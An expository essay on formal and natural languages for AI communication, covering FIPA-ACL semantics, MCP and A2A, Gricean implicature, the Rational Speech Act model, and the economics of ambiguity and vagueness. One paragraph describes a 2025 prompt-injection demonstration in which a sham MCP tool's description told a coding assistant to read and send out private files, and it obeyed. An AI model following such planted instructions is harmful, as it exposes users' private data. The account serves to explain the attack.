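Programs do not need years of practice to follow a grammar, so a formal language might suit them better than it suits people. *Building A Unified AI-centric Language System* (2025), which proposes a language for AI, says that Lojban is well suited in theory to machine parsing but that little data exists in it. Engineers had designed formal languages for programs to use with each other long before that.

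In the early 1990s American researchers developed KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. A KQML message has a type, such as "ask" or "tell", and specifies the sender, the receiver and the language of its content. It can also specify an ontology, a list of defined terms that both programs share. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, later produced a similar language, FIPA-ACL, and defined each type of message in a logic of belief and intention.

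Its "inform" message is for telling another program that something is true. When program i informs program j that φ, FIPA's definition is:

- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes φ or believes its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but thinks one of the two more likely. Suppose a warehouse program informs a purchasing program that order 512 has arrived. The warehouse program must believe this, and it must not believe that the purchasing program already has a view on it. The message is meant to make the purchasing program believe it too, though that program may decide not to if it distrusts the sender. If the purchasing program wrongly believes that the order has arrived, the warehouse program should use "disconfirm" instead.

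The definition is exact, but it is hard to tell whether a program complies with it. Munindar Singh made this objection in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), and Michael Wooldridge made a related one in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998). An observer can read the message about order 512 but cannot see what the warehouse program believes. Even someone with its source code may not know which of its internal states to count as beliefs. A company could therefore claim that its program follows the standard, and no one else would be able to check.

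Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. By sending "inform", the warehouse program would commit itself to the claim that the order has arrived. If the order is still at sea, the program has broken its commitment, whatever it believed. An observer can check this using only the message and the facts about the order. This definition does not distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, but the difference may not matter much to a business that has paid for missing goods.

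Neither definition specifies what "arrived" means, so the programs' shared ontology has to define it. Otherwise the warehouse program may record an order as arrived when the lorry reaches the gate, while the purchasing program processes that record as meaning that someone has unpacked and counted the goods.

### Plain English in a formal envelope

Newer protocols for AI agents formally define much less of what a message means. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect language models to tools and data, and Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 to let agents give each other tasks. Both use messages with a fixed structure that programs can check, but much of the content can be in ordinary language.

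An MCP tool for booking restaurants, for example, has a name, a description in English and a formal schema for its inputs. The schema might require a date and a whole number of guests. A program can then reject a request for "several" guests before it reaches the restaurant. But if the schema accepts any text as a date, it will accept "03/04", which means 3 April to a British reader and March 4 to an American one. The designer can prevent this by requiring the year, month and day in a fixed order.

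A schema for "somewhere quiet near the station" is harder to write. In A2A, one agent can send this phrase to another as plain text. The protocol tracks the task's status, and one status means that the agent needs more input to continue. This gives the second agent a standard way to ask how near is near enough, but it has to recognize that it should ask. MCP and A2A avoid Singh's objection because they don't define messages by what agents believe. Their rules cover the form of a message, and the models interpret the rest.

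This arrangement makes it easy to connect programs from different companies, but a valid message can still have harmful content. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack using an MCP tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description, which the model reads to learn how to use the tool, also contained instructions to read private files and pass on their contents, and a coding assistant followed them. The description was text, as the protocol required, and the formal rules did not distinguish an explanation of the tool from an order to the model.

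Agents also misunderstand each other when nobody is attacking them. Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records of language-model agents working together in several systems and identified 14 kinds of failure. In one case, an agent had to log in to an account, and a second agent had access to documentation showing that the username should be a phone number. The second agent did not mention this, and the first kept trying to log in without asking what was wrong. The study was not a test of MCP or A2A, but a standard message format would not have fixed this problem. The second agent could easily have written the missing sentence in English or in a formal language if it had worked out that the first one needed it.

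## What listeners work out from context

The designers of Lojban and KQML wanted to leave listeners as little to guess as possible. In ordinary conversation, speakers leave a lot unsaid, and listeners usually guess it correctly. *Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher Paul Grice, explains how listeners do this.

### From what is said to what is meant

Grice observed that people in a conversation usually share some purpose and expect each other to contribute to it. He called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in four groups of maxims:

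- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Speakers often break these maxims. But listeners assume that speakers are broadly following them, and they can use that assumption as a premise. Take the earlier example of the teacher who reports that some of the students passed. A parent who hears this can reason as follows:

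1. She said that some of them passed.
2. "All of them passed" would have been more informative, just as short and just as relevant.
3. If she believed that all of them had passed, she would have said so.
4. She has marked the papers, so she knows whether they all passed.
5. Therefore they did not all pass, and she expects me to work this out.

Grice claimed that people must be able to work out an implicature through such steps, not that they consciously go through them.

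Step 4 comes from context. If the teacher has marked only half the papers, the parent should conclude only that the teacher doesn't yet know whether all the students passed. The teacher can also cancel the suggestion that not all of them passed, since "Some of them passed, in fact all of them did" is not a contradiction. If a logician adds that suggestion to the formula as another conjunct, ¬∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x)), the teacher can no longer cancel it, because the formula then contradicts the claim that all of them passed.

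In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver infers that, as far as the passer-by knows, the garage is open and has petrol to sell. This is not part of the sentence's literal meaning, but the answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by knew that the garage was closed or had no petrol.

People make such inferences even about mathematical notation, as Juba, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Compression without a common prior* (2011). Mathematicians read log 1/p(x) as log(1/p(x)), but log x/x as log(x)/x. The opposite grouping would make either expression equal zero, and a writer who meant zero would have written 0.

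### A calculation with three objects

The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, adds to Grice's account a way to calculate how confident a listener should be in an inference. Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. A speaker wants to pick out one of them with a single word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", and she says "blue".

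The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only which objects each word is true of and divides the probability equally among them:

| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model then adds a speaker who wants this listener to find the right object. She chooses each word with a probability proportional to that word's number in her object's column, raised to the power of a rationality parameter, here 1. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" score equally, so she says each with probability 1/2. If she means the blue circle, "blue" scores 1/2 and "circle" scores 1. Dividing each score by their sum, 3/2, gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. She never says "blue" if she means the green square.

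Finally, a listener who knows how the speaker chooses her words works backwards with Bayes' rule. If he thought beforehand that each object was equally likely, then on hearing "blue" he gives the blue square a probability of

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 0) = (1/6) / (5/18) = 3/5.

The blue circle gets the other 2/5. The listener favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

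A higher rationality parameter makes the speaker more likely to choose the most informative word. When the parameter is 4, she calls the blue circle "blue" one time in 17, and the listener's probability for the square rises to 17/19, or about 89%. Context can affect what the listener expects before the speaker says anything. He might initially think the circle is twice as likely as either square, perhaps because she has been looking at it. If the parameter is 1 again, he would then give the circle a probability of 4/7 after hearing "blue".

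The same method works for the teacher's report. Suppose it is equally likely that all the students passed and that some but not all did, and she can say either "some" or "all". If only some passed, she has to say "some". If all passed, she says "some" with probability 1/3. On hearing "some", the parent should give "not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4. Grice's argument also concludes "not all", but leaves out the remaining 1/4 probability that all passed.

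The result depends on what else the speaker could have said. If she can also say "blue square" and "blue circle" at no extra effort, the probability of the square after "blue" drops from 3/5 to 5/9. Whoever builds the model has to list these alternatives, but in conversation listeners also have to judge for themselves which other sentences the speaker might have considered.

### Why an efficient language looks ambiguous

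Grice explained how listeners recover what speakers leave out, but not whether leaving things out benefits a language. Noam Chomsky thought that ambiguity counted against the idea that language evolved for communication. He said in 2002 that if the aim is for people never to misunderstand each other, "language is not well designed". Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue the opposite, because any efficient means of communication will look ambiguous out of context, as long as context carries some information about meaning.

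Their argument uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If M is the set of possible meanings and P(m) the probability that the speaker intends meaning m, then

H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m).

The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. H[M|C] is the average uncertainty about M that remains once the listener knows the context C.

The English words "bat" and "duck" can serve as an example:

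| Word | At the zoo | At a cricket match |
|---|---|---|
| "bat" | a flying mammal | a wooden club |
| "duck" | a water bird | a batter's score of nought |

Suppose all four meanings are equally likely, and people talk about the animals only at the zoo and about cricket only at the match. Without context, the uncertainty about the meaning, H[M], is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At either place only two meanings are possible, so the uncertainty given the context, H[M|C], is 1 bit, and two words are enough to resolve it. A language with a separate word for each meaning would need four words, and half the information in each word would repeat what the listener already knew from the context.

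Someone who finds the word "bat" on a slip of paper still has two meanings to choose from. When context is informative, the uncertainty about meaning without it, H[M], is greater than the uncertainty with it, H[M|C]. A language that conveys only what the context leaves open will therefore always look ambiguous to people who examine its words in isolation, because, as Shannon proved, 1 bit of information can't reliably remove 2 bits of uncertainty.

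Piantadosi and colleagues also argue that reusing words can save effort. If "bat" is easier to say than a new word for the club, and the two meanings rarely come up in the same situation, people save effort each time they use "bat" for the club.

Both arguments hold only if speaker and listener have much the same language and expectations and are equally good at using context. Inference must also take little effort, an assumption Piantadosi and colleagues take from the linguist Stephen Levinson, who wrote that "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". If listeners had to stop and think about every "bat", the time they lost could outweigh what speakers saved.

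The example is also simplified, since visitors to a zoo sometimes talk about cricket. If one remark in ten at the zoo is about cricket, and one in ten at the match is about animals, H[M|C] rises to about 1.47 bits. The two words still supply only 1 bit, so a listener who always assumes the usual meaning will be wrong one time in ten. Whether that matters depends on how serious a mistake would be. Pilots say "Bravo" and "Delta" instead of the letters B and D, accepting longer names because a mishearing could be dangerous.

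The argument allows for a good deal of ambiguity but does not show that every instance is useful. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that a language could be both ambiguous and inefficient, for example if it left out information that the context did not supply.

Speakers do sometimes leave out such information. Piantadosi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005) in which people named objects for a listener. When the scene contained a large bat and a small one of the same kind, they tended to say "small bat". They were much less likely to add a word when the scene contained a baseball bat and an animal bat. Piantadosi and colleagues conclude that ambiguity causes too little trouble in real life for speakers to guard against it. But both bats were in view, so the listener could not tell from the scene which one the speaker meant. The speakers seem to have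 relied on habit, which works only when such scenes are rare.

### Counting meanings in dictionaries

The argument from entropy predicts only that ambiguity exists, which was already known. The argument about effort makes the testable prediction that the easiest words to use should have the most meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues tested this on English, German and Dutch, using a large electronic dictionary. They counted words as easy if they were short, frequent and made of common sequences of sounds.

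They first counted homophones, which are different words that sound the same, such as "we" and "wee". The noun "experiment" and the verb "experiment" also counted as two words.

| Language | Pronunciations | Words |
|---|---|---|
| English | 65,417 | 77,243 |
| German | 310,668 | 319,579 |
| Dutch | 277,522 | 292,563 |

In English, German and Dutch, shorter and more frequent pronunciations had more homophones, even after the researchers controlled for the other measures. Common sound sequences had the predicted effect in German and Dutch but not in English.

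They then counted the related senses of single English words, such as "run" in "John runs to the store" and "the train runs to Boston". The 20,582 nouns in this test had 41,206 senses in total. All three measures of ease had the predicted effect for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For instance, a word one standard deviation rarer than another of the same length and sound pattern had over a third fewer additional senses. A third test counted how many words each syllable appears in. Its results mostly matched the prediction, except that longer syllables appeared in more German words, not fewer.

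One weakness is that a word with many meanings will be frequent simply because people have more occasions to use it. Piantadosi and colleagues reply that frequency rises faster than this would explain. They also acknowledge that their three languages are historically related. They end by asking what theory other than efficient communication would predict this pattern.

### Vocabularies made at random

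Caplan, Kodner and Yang (2020), in *Miller's monkey updated*, took up the challenge with a program that invents words at random. The title refers to a 1957 thought experiment by the psychologist George Miller, who imagined a monkey hitting the keys of a typewriter. The strings between spaces would show the same pattern as real words, with short ones more frequent than long ones, even though the monkey isn't trying to communicate anything.

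Caplan and colleagues' program builds words by choosing each sound according to how often it follows the previous two in the real language. A word's frequency is the number of times the program produces it. The program gives each word one meaning, then distributes the remaining meanings at random, with each word's chance of receiving one proportional to its frequency. The program has no speakers, listeners or contexts, yet its vocabularies showed every significant correlation that Piantadosi and colleagues had found.

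Short words made of common sounds turn up more often in a random process, so they collect more meanings. Caplan and colleagues found the correlations for homophones and syllables in two versions of this process. The first let frequent words attract extra meanings, which arguably built part of the result into the process. The second gave a new meaning to an existing word with a similar meaning, or else generated a word at random.

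They also compared the second version with the history of English. Starting from about 29,000 words that existed in 1900, they had the program add new ones and compared these with 1,086 real words that English acquired during the century, such as "riboflavin" and "pulsar". The real words averaged 7.23 sounds and the random ones 5.86. English speakers had left many short, pronounceable words unused. Caplan and colleagues conclude that a language should at least do better than a random process before it is called efficient. But length isn't the only thing that matters. Although "riboflavin" is long, a chemist can infer something about the substance from the word's parts, which wouldn't be possible with a random short word.

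These results remove most of the support the dictionary counts gave the efficiency argument. They don't affect the mathematics, which shows what an efficient language would look like, not how English developed. Caplan and colleagues also doubt that inference is always easy, citing evidence that homophones can slow listeners down even when the context is clear.

In *Why do human languages have homophones?*, Trott and Bergen (2020) compared the number of homophones in five real languages with the number expected by chance. For each language, they generated ten artificial vocabularies that matched the real one in sound patterns and in the number of words of each length. The artificial vocabularies had more homophones than the real ones, and these were even more concentrated among short words with common sounds. Trott and Bergen suggest that languages may tend to avoid homophones.

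In their follow-up, *Languages are efficient, but for whom?* (2022), Trott and Bergen examined which words have fewer homophones than expected. Speakers would benefit if the most frequent words, which are quick to produce, had the most meanings, but listeners would then have to work out the intended meaning more often. Trott and Bergen therefore calculated how many homophones each word would have if meanings were spread according to sound patterns and length alone.

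English has 7,706 meanings for words of one syllable. Based on how common its sounds are, the expected share for "steak" is 0.0009 of them, or 6.94 meanings. One of those is the word itself, which leaves 5.94 expected homophones. The dictionary lists only two, a noun and a verb spelled "stake", so "steak" has 3.94 fewer than expected.

In English, Dutch, German, French, Japanese and Mandarin, this shortfall was larger for more frequent words. If one word was ten times as frequent as another, its shortfall was larger by about half a homophone in English and nearly two in Dutch. Trott and Bergen conclude that the pressure to reduce listeners' effort is stronger than the pressure to reduce speakers' effort.

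Other researchers had warned that simple statistical models of sound patterns can fit the existing words too closely, which could exaggerate the expected number of homophones. Trott and Bergen repeated the analysis with a neural network and got similar results. They did not test related senses, like those of "run", so their finding does not show that languages avoid ambiguity in general. Related senses are far more common than homophones and may even help people learn words. Natural languages already seem to limit homophones, and designers who ban them take this further. They may not gain much, because the homophones that remain are probably the ones that context resolves most easily.

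### When speaker and listener expect different things

The efficiency argument assumes that speaker and listener share their expectations. If their expectations matched exactly, they could use an extremely short code in which the number n stands for the nth most likely thought. But if the listener ranked the thoughts even slightly differently, the listener could misunderstand every message. Juba and colleagues designed a code that tolerates such differences, and it works more like a natural language.

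The speaker and listener share a dictionary that gives several possible meanings for each expression. The listener picks the meaning he finds most probable. The speaker doesn't know his exact probabilities, but she assumes that each is within a factor of α of hers. She then uses the shortest expression for which she considers her intended meaning more than α² times as probable as any of its other possible meanings.

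The factor has to be α² because the listener's probability for one meaning can be as low as the speaker's divided by α, while his probability for another is as high as hers multiplied by α. Say a zookeeper gives the animal a probability of 0.45 when someone says "bat", and the wooden club 0.05, so that the animal is 9 times as probable for her. If α is 2, a listener may put the animal as low as 0.225 and the club as high as 0.10, but he will still choose the animal, because 9 is more than 2². If α is 3, he may give both 0.15 and be unable to decide, because 9 is not more than 3². She then needs a longer expression, such as "fruit bat".

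Juba and colleagues prove that the average length of a message is at most H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits, where H(p) is the entropy of the speaker's expectations. Each doubling of α adds 2 bits to this limit, so being clear to a somewhat wider audience adds little length. At an α of 1,000, though, the limit rises by about 20 bits, enough to give each of a million meanings its own code. With such an audience, the ambiguous code is no longer guaranteed to be shorter, and the speaker might as well use an expression with only one meaning.

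### When one word is good enough

O'Connor (2015), in *Ambiguity Is Kinda Good Sometimes*, shows that a small vocabulary can be best even without help from context. In her model the sender sees one of many possible states, such as how ripe a fruit is, and sends a signal. The receiver chooses an action, and both do better the closer the action is to the ideal one for that state. The model also includes a penalty for each signal in the vocabulary, which represents the mental effort of learning and using it.

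In one example there are 100 states in a row, and the payoff is 100 minus the distance between the state and the action. With n signals, the best plan is to divide the row into n equal stretches and act as if the state were in the middle of its stretch. The average distance is then about 25/n. If each signal costs 1, the payoff is roughly

100 − 25/n − n,

which is highest at n = 5, where it equals 90. A separate signal for every state would remove all errors but cost 100, leaving nothing. If each signal costs 5, two signals are best.

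O'Connor calls a signal ambiguous if it covers several states for which different actions are ideal. In the terms used here, such a signal is underspecified. The stretches of states it covers have sharp boundaries, so the model does not explain vagueness, and neither does the argument from entropy. O'Connor contrasts this kind of signal with a word like "dangerous", which people apply to both rattlesnakes and scheming colleagues. No single action works for both, so the listener needs context to know what to do.

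Her result counts against the idea that a better language must make finer distinctions. It does not favour natural languages over formal ones, because a formal language can have broad terms too.

### Strangers, distant readers and opponents

Shared expectations are least reliable among strangers. In Juba and colleagues' terms, α is then large, and the speaker often doesn't know how large. Face to face, the listener can ask what the speaker meant, and the speaker can start with a short expression and add to it if the listener looks puzzled. A public notice has to be clear to everyone the first time, and a short request to a machine that doesn't ask questions has a similar problem.

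Distant readers lack the context that the writer relied on. If a zookeeper leaves the note "Feed the bat" on the zoo's kitchen table, the other keepers will understand it. A historian who finds the note in a box of unsorted papers has to resolve H[M], the uncertainty about its meaning without context, but the keeper supplied only enough information to resolve H[M|C], the uncertainty that remains when the context is known. The word "Feed" happens to rule out a wooden club, but "Move the bat" could refer to either the club or the animal. Writers also find it hard to notice what they have left out, because they still have the context in front of them.

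People with conflicting interests may understand each other's situation perfectly and still not cooperate. O'Connor describes a man who doesn't want his partner to know his age and says, "Well, I'm not 25 anymore." By Grice's reasoning, the partner should infer that he is not much older than 25, since otherwise he would have given a higher number, and the man is counting on that inference. Such remarks are common because, as a model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) shows, a sender whose interests conflict with the listener's often does best to reveal only roughly where the truth lies. A formal language would not prevent this, because Age(me) > 25 is exact and true but just as misleading.

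Readers can have conflicting interests too. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case from 1864, the buyers had agreed to buy cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships called *Peerless* had sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller delivered cotton from the December ship, and the buyers refused it, saying that they had meant the October one. By then neither side had any reason to accept the other's reading, and the court found for the buyers. Stating the month of sailing in the contract would have settled the matter, but someone would have had to know that there were two ships, so a contract written in predicate logic could have had the same defect.

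## Vague words and exact replacements

Context can explain how people manage with one word for two kinds of bat, but not why "tall" has borderline cases. In *Why is Language Vague?*, the economist Barton Lipman (2025) asks why English speakers don't agree that "tall" means over 6 foot 2. They could set a different height for each group, such as 15 inches for newborn babies and 6 foot 10 for professional basketball players.

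An expression can be precise without being very informative. "Over six feet" gives a listener less information than "6 foot 2", but it isn't vague, because every height either satisfies it or doesn't. The puzzle is about words that have no sharp boundary.

### From ten feet to one inch

Words without a boundary give rise to the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Lipman's version has two premises that are hard to deny:

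- Anyone who is 10 feet tall is tall.
- If someone is tall, so is anyone a thousandth of an inch shorter.

Applying the second premise 119,000 times leads to the conclusion that a person one inch tall is tall.

In classical logic, anyone who accepts the first premise and rejects the conclusion has to accept that ∃h (Tall(h) ∧ ¬Tall(h − 0.001)), where h is a height in inches. In other words, some height counts as tall although a thousandth of an inch less does not. This would be unremarkable if "tall" meant over 6 foot 2, since 74.001 inches would be tall and 74 inches would not. It is much harder to believe about "tall" as people actually use it.

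Philosophers disagree about what to say instead. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think that "tall" already has a sharp boundary but that nobody can know where it is. Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the boundary. On their view, it is true that "tall" has a boundary, because every acceptable way of drawing it puts it somewhere, but it is not true of any particular height that the boundary lies there.

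Fuzzy logic allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose the degree to which a person is tall falls evenly from 1 at 76 inches to 0 at 66 inches. Losing a thousandth of an inch then lowers the degree by 1/10,000, so each step of the paradox is almost perfectly true, but the small losses add up over 10,000 steps. Van Deemter writes in *Vagueness Facilitates Search* that no formal model of vagueness has been generally accepted.

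These theories show that a formal language can represent borderline cases. But someone who uses fuzzy logic still has to choose the numbers 76 and 66, which are as arbitrary as 6 foot 2.

### Two words at the airport

Lipman studies vagueness with a game. A speaker sees someone's height and sends a message to a hearer, who must choose an action without seeing the height. Both receive the same payoff, so the speaker has no reason to mislead the hearer. The speaker's strategy is pure if she always describes the same height with the same word. It is mixed if she sometimes picks the word at random, for example by calling a man of middling height "tall" on some days and "short" on others. Lipman treats a language as vague if the speaker's strategy is mixed.

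In his main example, the speaker has to describe Mr X to a hearer who is picking him up at an airport. Two other people are waiting there. The hearer can see who is tallest and who is shortest, but he can't measure anyone, and he can approach only one person. The payoff is 1 if that person is Mr X and 0 otherwise. Heights are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, and the speaker has only the words "tall" and "short".

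With no description at all, the hearer finds Mr X one time in three. Now suppose the speaker uses "tall" vaguely, and the probability that she says it equals Mr X's height, h. The hearer does best to approach the tallest person when he hears "tall" and the shortest when he hears "short". Mr X is the tallest with probability h², because both of the others have to be shorter, and the shortest with probability (1 − h)². The average payoff is

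∫₀¹ [h · h² + (1 − h)(1 − h)²] dh = 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5.

The speaker can improve on this. If Mr X's height is 0.6, "tall" succeeds with probability 0.36 and "short" with probability 0.16, yet she says "short" four times in ten. She should always say "tall" when he is above the median height, 0.5, and "short" when he is below it. The payoff is then

∫ from ½ to 1 of h² dh + ∫ from 0 to ½ of (1 − h)² dh = 7/24 + 7/24 ≈ 0.583.

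Lipman proves that no other use of two words does better, and that the best cutoff is the median however many people are waiting.

He compares this with another equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone). The speaker uses one word for heights between about 0.21 and 0.79 and the other for both very short and very tall people. When the hearer gets the second word, he picks the tallest or the shortest person at random. The payoff is only about 0.43. The example shows that people can get stuck with a bad language, but not that vagueness made it bad, because only the hearer's choice is random and both of the speaker's words have sharp boundaries.

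### Why a vague language cannot win

Lipman's first theorem covers every game of this kind. Let V* be the highest average payoff that any pair of strategies can reach. If a pair of mixed strategies reaches V*, then so does every pair of pure strategies that it mixes. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. The payoff from a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs from the pure strategies it mixes.
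2. None of those payoffs can be higher than V*, because V* is the maximum.
3. If none is higher than V* and their average is V*, each of them must equal V*.
4. The speaker can therefore pick one of the pure strategies and always use it without losing anything. The same reasoning then applies to the hearer.

Neither player can gain by departing from the resulting pair, since no payoff exceeds V*. A vague language can therefore do no better than the best precise one. The theorem holds however few words the speaker has, so a shortage of words does not justify vagueness.

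Lipman tries to answer several objections within the model. People can't judge heights exactly by eye, but a speaker could still use "tall" precisely, for instance whenever she thinks it at least 70% likely that someone is over six feet. Remembering a cutoff for every context would be hard, but that explains vagueness only if vague meanings are easier to remember, which no existing model shows. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury suggested that people learn a word from clear cases and work outwards, so they never find out where its boundary is. Lipman finds this plausible for "nice" or "red", but someone who wanted to know the boundary of "tall" could use a dictionary and a tape measure.

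Still, he does not think people should give up vague words. He finds it far-fetched that every society has put up with an inefficient language for thousands of years, and people would clearly find it harder to talk without vague words. He concludes that there is "something wrong with the model, not the world".

Lipman suspects that the problem is how the model treats knowledge. The speaker in the game either knows the height or knows exactly how likely she thinks each height is. But real people's view of the world may itself be vague, even before they try to describe it. In a 2025 postscript, Lipman says it had always seemed obvious to him that vagueness is useful, even to people who are trying to be clear, and he had wanted to show that standard game theory could not explain why. He also says he never meant mixed strategies to be the right definition of vagueness, only the closest thing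 to it he could find in the model.

### An open threshold

Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, think his mistake was in the definition. Someone who calls a square a "rectangle" half the time and a "rhombus" the other half is following a mixed strategy, but neither word is vague, because a square is clearly both.

On one definition, a vague word is one whose meaning contains an open threshold. "Gloria is tall" is true if her height is at least t, and "Around 40 people came" is true if the number is within t of 40, but neither sentence specifies t. The listener has to estimate t together with Gloria's height or the number of people.

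In their example, attendance at an event comes in tens from 0 to 80. The speaker is fairly sure that 40 people came and has ruled out only 0 and 80. The listener at first thinks every number equally likely, and every value of t from 0 to 40 as well. If 40 people came, "around 40" is true for all five values of t. If 30 came, it is true for four of them, and if nobody came, for only one. Counting all the combinations that make the sentence true gives 25, so the listener should assign 40 a probability of 5/25, 30 a probability of 4/25, and so on:

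| Attendance | Speaker's beliefs | Listener after "between 10 and 70" | Listener after "around 40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 70 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

"Between 10 and 70" excludes the numbers the speaker has ruled out but doesn't distinguish among the rest. "Around 40" tells the listener that she thinks 40 is the most likely number. Égré and Spector compare the two phrases using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)), where p(k) and q(k) are the probabilities that the speaker and the listener give to the number k. It measures how much more surprised the listener will be than the speaker, on average, when they learn the true number. The divergence is lower for "around 40"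 (0.65) than for "between 10 and 70" (0.89), so the vague sentence conveys her beliefs better.

This depends partly on the measure. The speaker could say "between 30 and 50", which covers 96% of her probability, but a listener who believes her would rule out the other 4%, and the divergence is infinite when the listener rules out anything she thinks possible. Égré and Spector defend this as a way of requiring her to be truthful. A less strict measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between her probabilities and the listener's. By that measure, "between 30 and 50" brings the listener closer to her beliefs (0.35) than "around 40" does (0.44). Whether the vague sentence is better therefore depends on how much a small risk of misleading the listener matters.

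The example doesn't contradict the theorem. A speaker who always says "around 40" when she has these beliefs is following a pure strategy, so her language is precise by Lipman's definition. He also points out in his postscript that the advantage of "around 40" would disappear if she could state her probabilities just as easily. Égré and Spector agree that a full account would have to include the extra effort of longer messages. It would also have to explain why someone who knows that 103 people came might still say "about a hundred".

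### Learning and searching

Vagueness could also persist without being useful in itself. In *The Evolution of Vagueness*, O'Connor (2013) simulates pairs of players who have to develop a language from scratch. As in her model of ripe fruit, both players still earn something when the receiver chooses nearly the right action.

Each player learns as if drawing coloured balls from urns. The sender has an urn for every state, with balls for the different signals, and when a signal succeeds she adds balls of its colour. In one version of the game, she adds them only to the urn for the state she has just seen. In another, she also adds them to the urns for neighbouring states, as people and animals do when they apply a lesson to similar situations. For example, after a success in state 5 that earns 4.61, she adds 4.61 balls to the urn for state 5, 2.79 to each of the urns for states 4 and 6, and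 0.62 to each of those for states 3 and 7.

Players who generalize in this way develop vague signals. Whenever a signal succeeds near its boundary, some of the new balls go into urns on the other side, so the boundary never becomes sharp. But they also learn faster. In a game with 1,000 states and four signals, the best of the generalizing players earned 89% of the highest possible payoff after a million rounds, compared with 41% for those who didn't generalize. When the players had more time or fewer states to learn, players with sharper signals tended to earn more.

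O'Connor accepts that vagueness is inefficient and explains it as a side effect of a good way to learn. She admits that a cleverer way of learning might be both fast and precise. Her explanation also leaves open why people who have learned a vague word don't then agree on a boundary, as astronomers and legislators sometimes do.

Speakers and hearers who have learned a word separately are likely to draw its boundary in different places. The theorem leaves this out because it assumes that the hearer knows the speaker's strategy. In van Deemter's illustration of the problem, someone has stolen a diamond from the Emperor of China, and the thief must be one of his 1,000 eunuchs. A dying witness says, "The thief is tall!"

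Suppose the Emperor thinks "tall" means taller than average. His men will search the tallest 500 people in random order, which takes 250 searches on average if the thief is among them. But if the witness also calls some shorter people tall, the thief may be among the other 500. If he is, the men will need 750 searches on average to find him. They would have done better to ignore the witness, since searching everyone in random order takes 500 on average.

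An emperor who recognizes borderline cases can search in a better order. Suppose 100 of the eunuchs are definitely tall and 400 borderline, and the thief is equally likely to be in either group. Searching the 100 first takes about ½ × 50 + ½ × (100 + 200) = 175 searches on average, while searching all 500 in random order takes about 250. If taller people are always more likely to be called tall, searching everyone in order of height, starting with the tallest, is better still.

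One could object that the Emperor needs only a ruler and the knowledge that people draw the line in different places. Van Deemter replies that someone who knows this already understands "tall" as a vague word. That seems fair, but it means that vagueness is useful because people disagree about the cutoff. If the witness and the Emperor had agreed on a well-chosen cutoff, and the witness could have judged heights accurately, a precise word would have served them at least as well. An exact definition is useful only to people who know it and can apply it, and the witness couldn't measure a thief he had only glimpsed in the dark.

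### Replacing a word on purpose

Sometimes people replace a vague word with an exact one. When astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, they couldn't say whether it was the tenth planet, because "planet" had no accepted definition. In 2006 they adopted one that excludes both Eris and Pluto.

Carnap's name for such a replacement was explication, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he set out four requirements for it. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, explains them using Carnap's example of replacing "warmer", in the sense of how things feel, with the concept of temperature:

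- **Similarity:** In most cases where one thing feels warmer than another, it also has a higher temperature.
- **Exactness:** Explicit rules govern the new concept, in this case rules for using a thermometer.
- **Fruitfulness:** The new concept helps scientists state general laws. By the ideal gas law, for instance, heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by a tenth.
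- **Simplicity:** The rules for temperature and the laws that mention it are simple.

The new concept doesn't have to agree with the old one in every case. On a cold day a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, because metal draws heat from the hand faster. A physicist who uses temperature in place of felt warmth loses a distinction that matters to people sitting outside, but gains a quantity that follows physical laws. Carnap thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not correct or incorrect, because the concept it replaces is too inexact to settle the question.

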